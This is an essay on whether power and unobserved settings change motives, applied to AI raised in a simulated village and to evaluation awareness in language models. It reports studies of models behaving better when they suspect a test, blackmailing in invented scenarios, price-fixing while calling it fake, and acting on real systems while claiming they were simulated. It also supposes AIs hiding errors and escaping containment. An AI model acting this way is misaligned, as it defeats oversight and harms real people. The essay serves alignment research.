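In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers from a distance. *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* (MacLellan, 2013) describes the design. Half the students could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, and they used persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts at influence. The other half always used persuasion, but they had no other option, so this difference is weak evidence about motives.

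In Kipnis's experiment, students with power also rated their workers lower and were less likely to think that the workers had motivated themselves. About 5 of the 14 students with power (35%) wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with about 11 of the 14 without power (79%). MacLellan asked several experts, and none knew of a published replication. MacLellan's own attempt to replicate the experiment had seven participants, too few to be conclusive.

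In 2003, Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a general theory that power makes people pay attention to rewards and act on impulse, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. This is compatible with the view that power reveals motives, because a kind person who stopped holding back would be more openly kind. In an experiment by Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh, which MacLellan summarises, students divided work between themselves and people who weren't there. Those who tended to think in terms of exchange gave the others more of the work, whereas those who cared more about others' needs took more themselves. Live Science's *Power Doesn't Corrupt, Study Suggests* reports a similar argument by Joe Magee, who said in 2008 that power might help Barack Obama make the changes he wanted instead of changing him.

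Much of the evidence for Keltner's theory comes from asking people to remember a time when they had power. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does power corrupt the mind?* that this method can reveal a study's purpose, so that people behave as they think the powerful are supposed to. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten experiments at 20 sites, failed to replicate one well-known finding from this method, that remembering power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view.

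Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real power over real money. In their first experiment, they made 162 Swiss business students leaders at random. By default a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to make the shares equal, or take 50 more at a total cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders could also take 150 more at a cost of 180. The followers were in the same room but never learned who had decided their pay. Giurge and colleagues later repeated the design with 149 leaders. The last two columns show how many leaders took extra money at their followers' expense:

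| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues (estimated) | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Extra options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but extra followers did so only in the original. Giurge and colleagues had excluded 14 leaders whose groups were so small that people might have guessed who was in charge. When they included those leaders, the effect of options was no longer significant.

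These experiments also changed how tempting it was to be selfish. The fourth option tripled the reward for selfishness, and when three followers shared the loss, each lost 20 points instead of 60. In both cases, leaders could have behaved worse without any change in what they wanted.

Bendahan's team then followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, they asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and told all the participants that only 3% had chosen the selfish option. After five decisions, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and after ten they also gained the most selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those without extra power made no selfish choices in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders with an honest personality were less selfish at the start, but gaining power still made them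 more selfish. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

This is good evidence that power worsens conduct, even when people have just said what the right conduct is. It is weaker evidence that power changes motives, because most of the increase came when the larger prize appeared, and nobody took the power away to see whether the leaders then behaved better. More than half of the leaders without extra power also broke their own standard at least once.

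A few results do suggest that people themselves change. Mead et al. (2018) found that power made people with high testosterone feel more entitled. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval, who concluded from a 2012 experiment that people adjust their moral principles to fit their situation and actions as much as they adjust their actions to fit their principles. An AI that did this might start by hiding one error to save time and end up believing that patients were better off not knowing about errors.

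The kind of power may matter too. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) describes three studies in Poland and the United States in which power over other people went with aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life had the opposite effect. An AI's makers could perhaps give it control over its own work without giving it authority over people.

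### Money without merit

In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies suggesting that richer people behave worse. In the best-known study, observers at a crossroads in California saw about 30% of the most expensive-looking cars cut in front of other drivers, compared with under 10% of the cheapest. The psychologist Gregory Francis soon calculated that seven successes out of seven were implausible for samples of that size. In 2023 Minah Jung and colleagues repeated the two traffic studies with larger samples and did not find the effect. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop posted envelopes containing money to the wrong addresses in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them than poor ones did, and the researchers attributed the difference to the financial pressure on the poor.

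Even if the original results had held up, they could not show that wealth changes anyone, because ruthless people may get rich more often. Lotteries are a better test, since chance decides who among the players wins and how much:

- Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald (2014) found that British winners moved towards the political right and became less egalitarian, and that larger wins had larger effects.
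- Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) found that American winners became more hostile to estate taxes, but their broader views on inequality hardly changed.
- David Cesarini and colleagues (2023) matched Swedish lottery players to criminal records and found no significant effect of winning on convictions. Their estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a fifth as large as the ordinary difference in crime between rich and poor.

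Sudden wealth therefore seems to change what people think they owe others, mostly in ways that suit their new interests, without making them noticeably more or less likely to commit crimes. Someone who turns against estate taxes after becoming rich may want the same things as before. But criminal convictions are a crude measure that would miss most meanness, and lottery winners still have to obey the law and get on with their neighbours. The studies provide little evidence about an AI whose money came with control over the people around it.

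### What people do when nobody can punish them

Oversight affects *q* and *F*, and two large studies show what happens when it changes. In 2003 and 2004 the economist Benjamin Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). Before construction began, he told randomly chosen villages that the government would certainly audit them, when the usual chance was about 4%. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them, checked local prices and wages, and compared the real cost with what each village claimed to have spent.

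About 24% of the spending was missing across all the villages. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the audited villages. One reason may be that the auditors mostly found procedural faults rather than proof of theft. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some may have replaced one kind of corruption with another. If a hospital audited its AI's prescriptions but not its conversations, the AI might likewise stop falsifying records and start talking patients out of complaining.

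Olken also invited villagers to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, but on average this made little difference. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the villagers' involvement reduced missing spending only where there was no audit. They argue that people leave the checking to the authorities when they can. Nurses might do the same if they knew that a safety team was monitoring the AI.

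All of the officials had faced some oversight. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York came closer to having none, at least when they parked their cars. Until late 2002, the city could ticket them but, because of diplomatic immunity, could not make them pay, and they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid in five years. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared diplomats from 149 countries. None of them could be forced to pay, so differences in their behaviour should reflect something they had brought from home.

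Diplomats from countries with more corruption left more tickets unpaid, and this remained true after Fisman and Miguel took account of national income, region and other differences. The Scandinavian missions had no unpaid tickets at all. There were plenty of exceptions, the largest being Kuwait, which had a fairly good reputation for honesty but the worst parking record. In November 2002 the city began to remove the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98%:

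| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year under immunity | After enforcement began |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Pakistan | 70.3 | 1.21 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |

The first part of this study is encouraging for anyone who hopes an AI's upbringing will last. Something from home kept the Scandinavians honest in a city that could not punish them, although their own foreign ministries might have disciplined them for running up an embarrassing bill.

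Less encouragingly, diplomats broke the rules more often the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was greatest among those from the least corrupt countries. They may have come to care less about the rules, or only learned that they could safely ignore them. In a brain-like AI, learning that a rule can be safely ignored could lead to caring less about it. Suppose the AI hides an error because it has noticed that nobody checks. Its motives haven't changed yet. But if everyone is relieved and nobody rebukes it, it learns that concealment is rewarding, and its dislike of concealment, *c*, will start to fall.

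### Byrnes's pessimist and optimist

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers whether an AI with the two drives he proposes, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, would remain kind and honest under an extreme imbalance of power. He had changed his mind about this repeatedly, so he presents the question as an argument between two sides of himself.

The pessimist starts with the theory that people mostly want status, though he doesn't think it explains everything. An AI with this motive and enough power could brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it even more. His other example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but he has that thought only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A sufficiently powerful AI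 could devise lies for which getting caught was as inconceivable as "a static spinning spherical octagon", and nothing would then stop it from lying. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another, but would not make a vastly more powerful AI treat people well.

The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which doesn't depend on getting anything from others. People sometimes act to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, and they can't be scheming to brainwash the cartoon character, because it doesn't exist. The pessimist points out that some people write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them, but the optimist dismisses this as rare.

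The pessimist then concedes that pride may work for a while, but argues that in the long run it needs occasional contact with real approval and a real chance of being caught, because people deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist gives Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He had a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need such contact, some mechanism must produce the need, and programmers might be able to adjust it in an AI. The pessimist doubts this. If the AI's desires keep updating, they will eventually fit a world in which nobody catches it, and stopping the updates causes other problems.

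They leave that unresolved, and the optimist returns to the example of honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is happy to disagree with people in public when he is confident he is right, though he knows they will be annoyed and think less of him. So fear of disapproval can't be the main reason for his honesty. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and dislikes failing at that even in private. The optimist adds that caution is very different from kindness, since a ruthless AI that only feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

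Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme imbalances of power, but that this "is not automatic" and requires the right setup. In the setup he prefers, pride in honesty grows out of an innate dislike of confusion instead of a wish to please. One reader suggested that the pessimist could make a stronger reply, which is that someone who stands by an unpopular view may be counting on others to agree eventually, so even this kind of pride could depend on approval.

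The human evidence is compatible with this conclusion. Of the 67 leaders in Bendahan's experiment who gained power and had not endorsed selfishness, 13 never acted selfishly, even though no follower could have identified them. So some people behave well without the threat of exposure, but most of this group acted selfishly at least once, for a few dollars each time. Even the 13 knew that the experimenters would see the results.

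Power could also let an AI change the standards it is proud of meeting. In a second exchange, the pessimist imagines an AI that wants to maximize people's pleasure and respect society's norms. It might do both by gradually shifting the norms until they allowed it to keep everyone permanently drugged. The optimist answers that an AI with any foresight would notice what it was doing and, if it was proud of its influence on the world, would object. Byrnes no longer thinks this problem is unsolvable in principle, but he doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

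Another proposal may depend even more on people keeping some power. In a comment on the same post, a reader argued that a strongly risk-averse AI would accept a small, certain payment for good work rather than gamble on rebellion. Byrnes replied that this works only while people control what the AI can get. An AI running on a hundred servers, with a hundred incomes of its own, would have no special reason to do as they asked for $500. The reader disagreed, because in the proposal the AI's attitude to a given risk stays the same however rich it becomes. The reader accepted that a superintelligent AI acting on its own could take over at little risk, but argued that people could then let it control the payments, so that cooperating would be at least as likely to pay off as rebelling. Byrnes had already objected that an AI released to act freely would itself be out of human control, which would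 not count as success for people.

### Rehearsing power in the village

A childhood among equals may never show which kind of motive an AI has. Suppose that it makes an error and could hide it, and that discovery would cost it 50 points of whatever it values. These invented numbers show how strong its own dislike of deceit, *c*, would have to be to keep it honest:

| Situation | Gain from hiding the error | Chance of discovery | Dislike of deceit needed |
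|---|---|---|---|
| Among neighbours in the village | 10 | 40% | None |
| On a night shift at the hospital | 10 | 2% | 9 |
| In charge of the hospital | 100 | 0% | 100 |

In the village, the risk of discovery alone outweighs the gain from lying, so an AI that didn't mind deceit would behave exactly like one whose dislike of it was 50. The indifferent AI would start lying on its first night shift, while the other would stay honest until somebody put it in charge. The village wouldn't have strengthened the dislike either, because the neighbours already kept both AIs honest.

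The makers could test whether power changes the AI's motives by giving it power in the simulation before release. Cannell's supreme-power test is the most extreme version of this. They could start smaller, by putting the AI in charge of the village's only well or its medicine. If the AI ran at 1,000 times the speed of a brain, they could watch it govern for 31 years, as long as Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore, in about 11 days.

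The AI's makers could also run an experiment that researchers can't run on people. They would save the AI, give power to one copy and not to another, and later take it away. At each stage, every copy would face the same small temptation, with the same chance of being caught. If the copy given power behaved worse only when the stakes were higher, power would have revealed motives it already had. If it also gave in to the small temptation after losing power, ruling would have changed its motives. And if the makers let several AIs compete for the position, they could check whether the winners had been less honest than the losers beforehand.

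One difficulty with simulated power is deciding what to do when a ruler abuses it. If the makers step in and punish the ruler, it learns that someone has power over even the most powerful villager, and it may later behave well only while it believes this is still true. If they do nothing, the ruler benefits from the abuse, and they are training it to be a tyrant. They could avoid both problems by discarding the copies that had ruled and releasing one that never had. But the released AI would then have no practice with power, and its makers would be relying on it to resemble the copies they had tested. Even if none of 50 separately raised rulers had abused its power, the true rate of abuse could still be nearly 6%.

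The AI might also just act the way it thinks rulers act. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to play guards or prisoners, and the guards soon began to mistreat the prisoners. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes Maria Konnikova's view that the experiment showed how institutions and people's expectations shape behaviour. The article adds that personality matters too, and that a small group of young men could not represent everyone. If all the kings in the village's stories were generous, a generous reign would be weak evidence about the AI's own motives. Its makers could raise some copies on stories of cruel kings and see whether those copies still ruled kindly.

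The source of the AI's power at the hospital would be the hardest thing to reproduce. A village ruler has power because the simulation's rules give it power, and its subjects can understand what it does with the well. The hospital AI's power would come partly from understanding medicine better than the people around it, who might watch it make a harmful decision without recognising the harm. To rehearse that, the makers would have to surround the AI with much less capable villagers, and they would need a way to judge its decisions without being as capable as it was.

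## Whether an AI behaves the same once it knows what is simulated

If an AI raised in a simulated village suspected that it was being tested, it would have a reason to behave well that had nothing to do with its neighbours. Its makers then couldn't tell whether it cared about the neighbours or only wanted to pass. Another problem is that the AI will find out, before release or soon after, that the neighbours it nursed were software and that someone arranged their illnesses to teach it. It may then change its mind about whatever it came to value among them.

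### Agents that have never heard of simulation

Cannell wants to keep agents from suspecting that they are in a simulation, which is one reason the agents in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* have no concept of a computer or a simulation. He expects that even a genius raised this way would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and he dismisses an agent realizing it is simulated and hacking its way out as bad science fiction.

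Religion worries Cannell more, since an agent that expects a god to judge it may be kind for that reason alone. Most human religions have developed an afterlife or reincarnation that depends on conduct, though he lists some Greek philosophers and Confucianism as exceptions. If agents won't stay atheists, he would give them a religion whose judgements have little to do with kindness. Aztec religion comes close, since the Aztecs believed that warriors who died in battle accompanied the sun and that people killed by lightning had a paradise of their own.

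The simulation's design could also lead agents to religious beliefs. Cannell suggests that copies of an agent living in different worlds might share memories, which they would experience as dreams. An agent that kept dreaming about lives it had never lived might reasonably start to believe in reincarnation.

The main weakness of this approach is that the AI in the hospital will read about computers, tests and other AIs after its release, and its makers will know only how it behaved before it knew about these things. Raising a new AI in the real world, as Cannell mostly intends, doesn't remove the problem, because that AI would hear about simulations as it grew up and none of the tested agents did.

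### An AI that thinks it may always be watched

The opposite approach is to encourage the AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which our universe is a simulation that an outside optimiser runs to collect training data from human lives, much as engineers use simulations to train robots. An AI that held this view would have three reasons to protect people: the simulation exists to collect data from them, the AI's own existence ends if the optimiser stops the run, and the optimiser sees everything. Coerced or uniform lives would yield poor data, so the AI should also leave people free to live differently from one another. The AI would know that people had constructed the worldview and would treat it as an open hypothesis.

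Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to Simulation Theology, *q* the chance that a harmful plan would make the optimiser intervene or end the run, *L* the value the AI places on the run continuing, and *G* what it expects to gain from the plan. The plan is then irrational whenever

*pqL* > *G*.

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *L* is 1,000 and *G* is 40. An AI that gives the theory a 10% chance is deterred, because *pqL* is 50, which is more than *G*. If its belief falls to 1%, *pqL* is 5 and it goes ahead.

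Habdank accepts that the deterrent is only as strong as the belief, that an AI could profess the belief without holding it, and that nobody has yet trained a model on it. An AI from the village would have a further reason to doubt Simulation Theology's assumption that the optimiser has no use for an AI outside the simulation and would let it end when the simulation does. Its own makers raised it in a simulation and then took it out, so it might expect to survive the end of another one.

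Belief in an all-seeing observer would also make the AI's kindness harder to interpret, which is why Cannell avoids instilling that belief. Habdank responds by relying on the purpose first and the observer last. He proposes comparing models trained on the whole worldview with models trained on an observer alone, a threat alone, or a plain statement that human flourishing matters. If the plain statement worked as well as the whole worldview, developers should prefer it.

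Thinking that the world is simulated doesn't necessarily make anyone kinder. Habdank cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that an AI might behave in ways it expected its simulators to reward. Habdank also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people who might be in a simulation should live more for today and care less about others. How they should act depends on what they think the simulation is for.

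### How well current models recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the request came from a genuine need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

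An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 when models acted as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in that study still did worse than a simple human baseline.

These scores come from asking models directly, so they don't show how often a model would raise the question unprompted. A model might also answer dishonestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined models' internal activity, which distinguished test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 in all six models studied.

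The models may be partly recognising style. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge scored Claude's conversations as the most real. An AI that grew up among villagers played by language models would know their style extremely well, but would have nothing to compare that style with until it met real people. After that, it might recognise any further simulation within a few sentences.

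### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into invented workplaces where harmful acts such as blackmail would serve their goals. In one version, the researchers told Claude to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. Habdank reports that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. The scenario was invented either way, so Claude's good behaviour when it recognised a test would have been a poor guide to what it would do when it thought the stakes were real. But because Claude made this judgement itself, something else in its reasoning might have affected both the judgement and its behaviour.

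To find out whether the belief matters, researchers have to change it themselves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research, describes a study of scheming in which Apollo and OpenAI did this. When they removed a model's reasoning about being in a test, it acted covertly more often, and when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript, it acted covertly less often. Ivanov quotes a similar result from an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a new model), in which suppressing one internal signal associated with testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

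Some newer models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

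Developers are finding their tests harder to interpret because models can recognise them. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results from its blackmail scenarios because the model so often said it was in a test. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios, but a model could also do better because it recognises them, without having better motives.

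The system card for Mythos 5.2 also covers how often evaluation awareness affected a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card includes little about whether the choices became better or worse.

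An AI can behave worse when it knows it is in a simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model running a simulated business that called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then fixed prices anyway. It often excused its conduct by saying that nobody real was affected. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found in 2026 that recognising an artificial setting did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour. Gemini acted unethically more often when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a test of ability.

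A small change to Habdank's formula shows how suspicion can either restrain an AI or release it. Let *p* now be the probability the AI gives to being in any simulation, and let *H* be how much it would mind hurting real people. If it doesn't mind hurting simulated ones, it will do harm only when

*G* > *pqL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

With *H* at 100, the gain needed to tempt it is:

| Chance it gives to being in a simulation | If it expects little from the observer (*qL* = 20) | If it expects a lot (*qL* = 500) |
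|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 60 | 300 |
| 90% | 28 | 460 |

Suspicion restrains the AI only if *qL* is greater than *H*, that is, if it fears the observer more than it minds hurting people. So an AI successfully raised to care about real people could behave worse once it doubted that its patients were real. To prevent this, the AI would have to care about anyone who might be real, or about simulated people as well.

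### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during security exercises it had told them were simulated. Anthropic then studied how one of them, Mythos 5, had judged its surroundings. When other copies of the model were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they took 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers interrupted it at different points to ask whether it might be affecting the real world, it acknowledged that it might in up to 88% of its answers early on, but in almost none later.

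Stronger signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to say they might be, but did not significantly change what it did. It mostly stopped only when told unambiguously that the system was real. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Its professed belief in a simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse.

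Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the exercise, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They acted harmfully only after saying the setting was simulated. They were right this time, so the result is uncertain evidence about what they would do in a real setting.

An AI from the village could make this mistake more easily. Cannell remarks that an agent from a cartoon world would have no more reason to accept our reality as real than we would have to accept a world with four spatial dimensions. He gives this as a reason agents won't see through the simulation, but it is a drawback for any agent that later moves to the real world. On the AI's first day at the hospital, a real patient might look less like a person to it than a villager did. If it gave a patient a fatal dose, it would have a strong motive to conclude that the patient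 had never been real.

Learning that the village was simulated could make the AI's doubt worse, because it would know that its makers had already deceived it about a whole world. Suppose they rehearse the release 19 times in simulation, telling the AI each time that the hospital is real, and then say the same when they actually release it. If the AI knows this and has no other evidence, it should think there is a 5% chance that it is in the real hospital. Even evidence a hundred times as likely in the real hospital as in a rehearsal would raise that only to 84%. The announcement would be more credible if the makers had never made it falsely, but then they could not use a rehearsal to test how the AI behaves when it believes the announcement.

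### What the AI might revise about its childhood

There is much less evidence on how an AI would feel about its upbringing once it knew it had been simulated. If Sympathy Reward works as Byrnes thinks, an AI that decided the villagers had felt nothing might no longer enjoy remembering how it comforted them, but it would still find it rewarding to comfort a patient it believed to be real. It would then lose some affection for the village without becoming indifferent to patients.

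Values that depended on the villagers' approval look more fragile, since there may have been nobody there to approve. But Byrnes's optimist pointed out that people can want to look good to a cartoon character, so an old neighbour might keep some influence even after the AI learned that the neighbour was software. Trust in the makers is probably more at risk. They taught the AI to be honest while hiding from it that its world was simulated. An AI that had learned to admire honest people might stop admiring its makers and wonder what else they had hidden.

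### How far language models are a guide

Language models have read about AI testing, including accounts of particular tests, so many of them recognise test-like situations. Agents raised in a sealed simulated village could be kept from learning about testing at all. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes something similar for current models: filtering details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods out of their training data. Cam expects this to help but says the argument still relies heavily on intuition and needs experiments. If a filtered model still worked out that it was in a test, Cannell's hope of keeping agents unaware that they are in a simulation would look much weaker.

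Many test scenarios are also short, and an odd detail can reveal that they are tests. The village would be the only world the AI had ever known, so its oddities would seem normal. Current models are therefore a poor guide to what the AI would suspect before release. They are more useful for predicting what it might do afterwards, when it too will have read about tests and may look for signs of one.

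### Telling the AI in stages

The makers could tell the AI before they release it, and do so gradually enough to see which step changes its behaviour:

| What the AI learns | What its makers could check |
|---|---|
| Dolls and puppets can imitate people | Whether it treats them differently from its neighbours |
| Machines can run small artificial worlds | How it treats the creatures in a world it controls |
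| Its village is one of these worlds | Whether it still helps its neighbours |
| Real people exist, and it can talk to some of them | Whether its concern extends to them |
| The hospital is real | How it works there under close supervision |

At the third step, the makers could tell fifty copies that the village is simulated and not tell another fifty. If the informed copies became crueller to their neighbours, the makers would have found a serious problem while they could still act on it. If both groups stayed equally kind, the result would mean less, because the informed copies would also know that somebody might be watching. Habdank adds that a small gap between watched and unwatched behaviour is reassuring only if harm is rare in both, since an AI that was equally cruel in both would also show no gap.

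A single announcement may not be enough for the last step to work. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier. A brain-like AI might remember better, but its makers could still repeat the message through experience, such as by having it meet patients' families and see what its mistakes did to them.

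They could also begin with a mixture of real and invented cases. The AI would read charts and recommend treatments, knowing that some of the patients were real and that a doctor would check every recommendation, but not which cases were which. This would be honest, and it would let the makers compare the AI's work on real and invented patients. The approach partly applies a point from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute. A test result can still represent real use when the task makes a model suspect a test, as long as the same tasks occur in real use and arouse the same suspicion.

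*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes sustaining such doubt indefinitely by making real use resemble a safety test. That might restrain an AI that was waiting for proof that nobody was testing it, but it would give an AI that cared about real patients an excuse to care less about each of them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests the safer habit of behaving "as if the consequences may be real". The makers could reward that habit in the mixed cases before they let the AI treat anyone unsupervised.

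The makers would have to finish any test that depends on the AI's ignorance before telling it that the village is simulated. A copy saved beforehand would let them repeat those tests, but the informed AI would know there was an outside world to reach. Cannell warns that an AI somewhat more capable than people might be hard to contain once it knew it was in a simulation and had read much of the internet. The makers could delay that danger by telling the AI while its library still contained no computer science, and by letting it talk to real people only through staff who knew what it had not yet learned.
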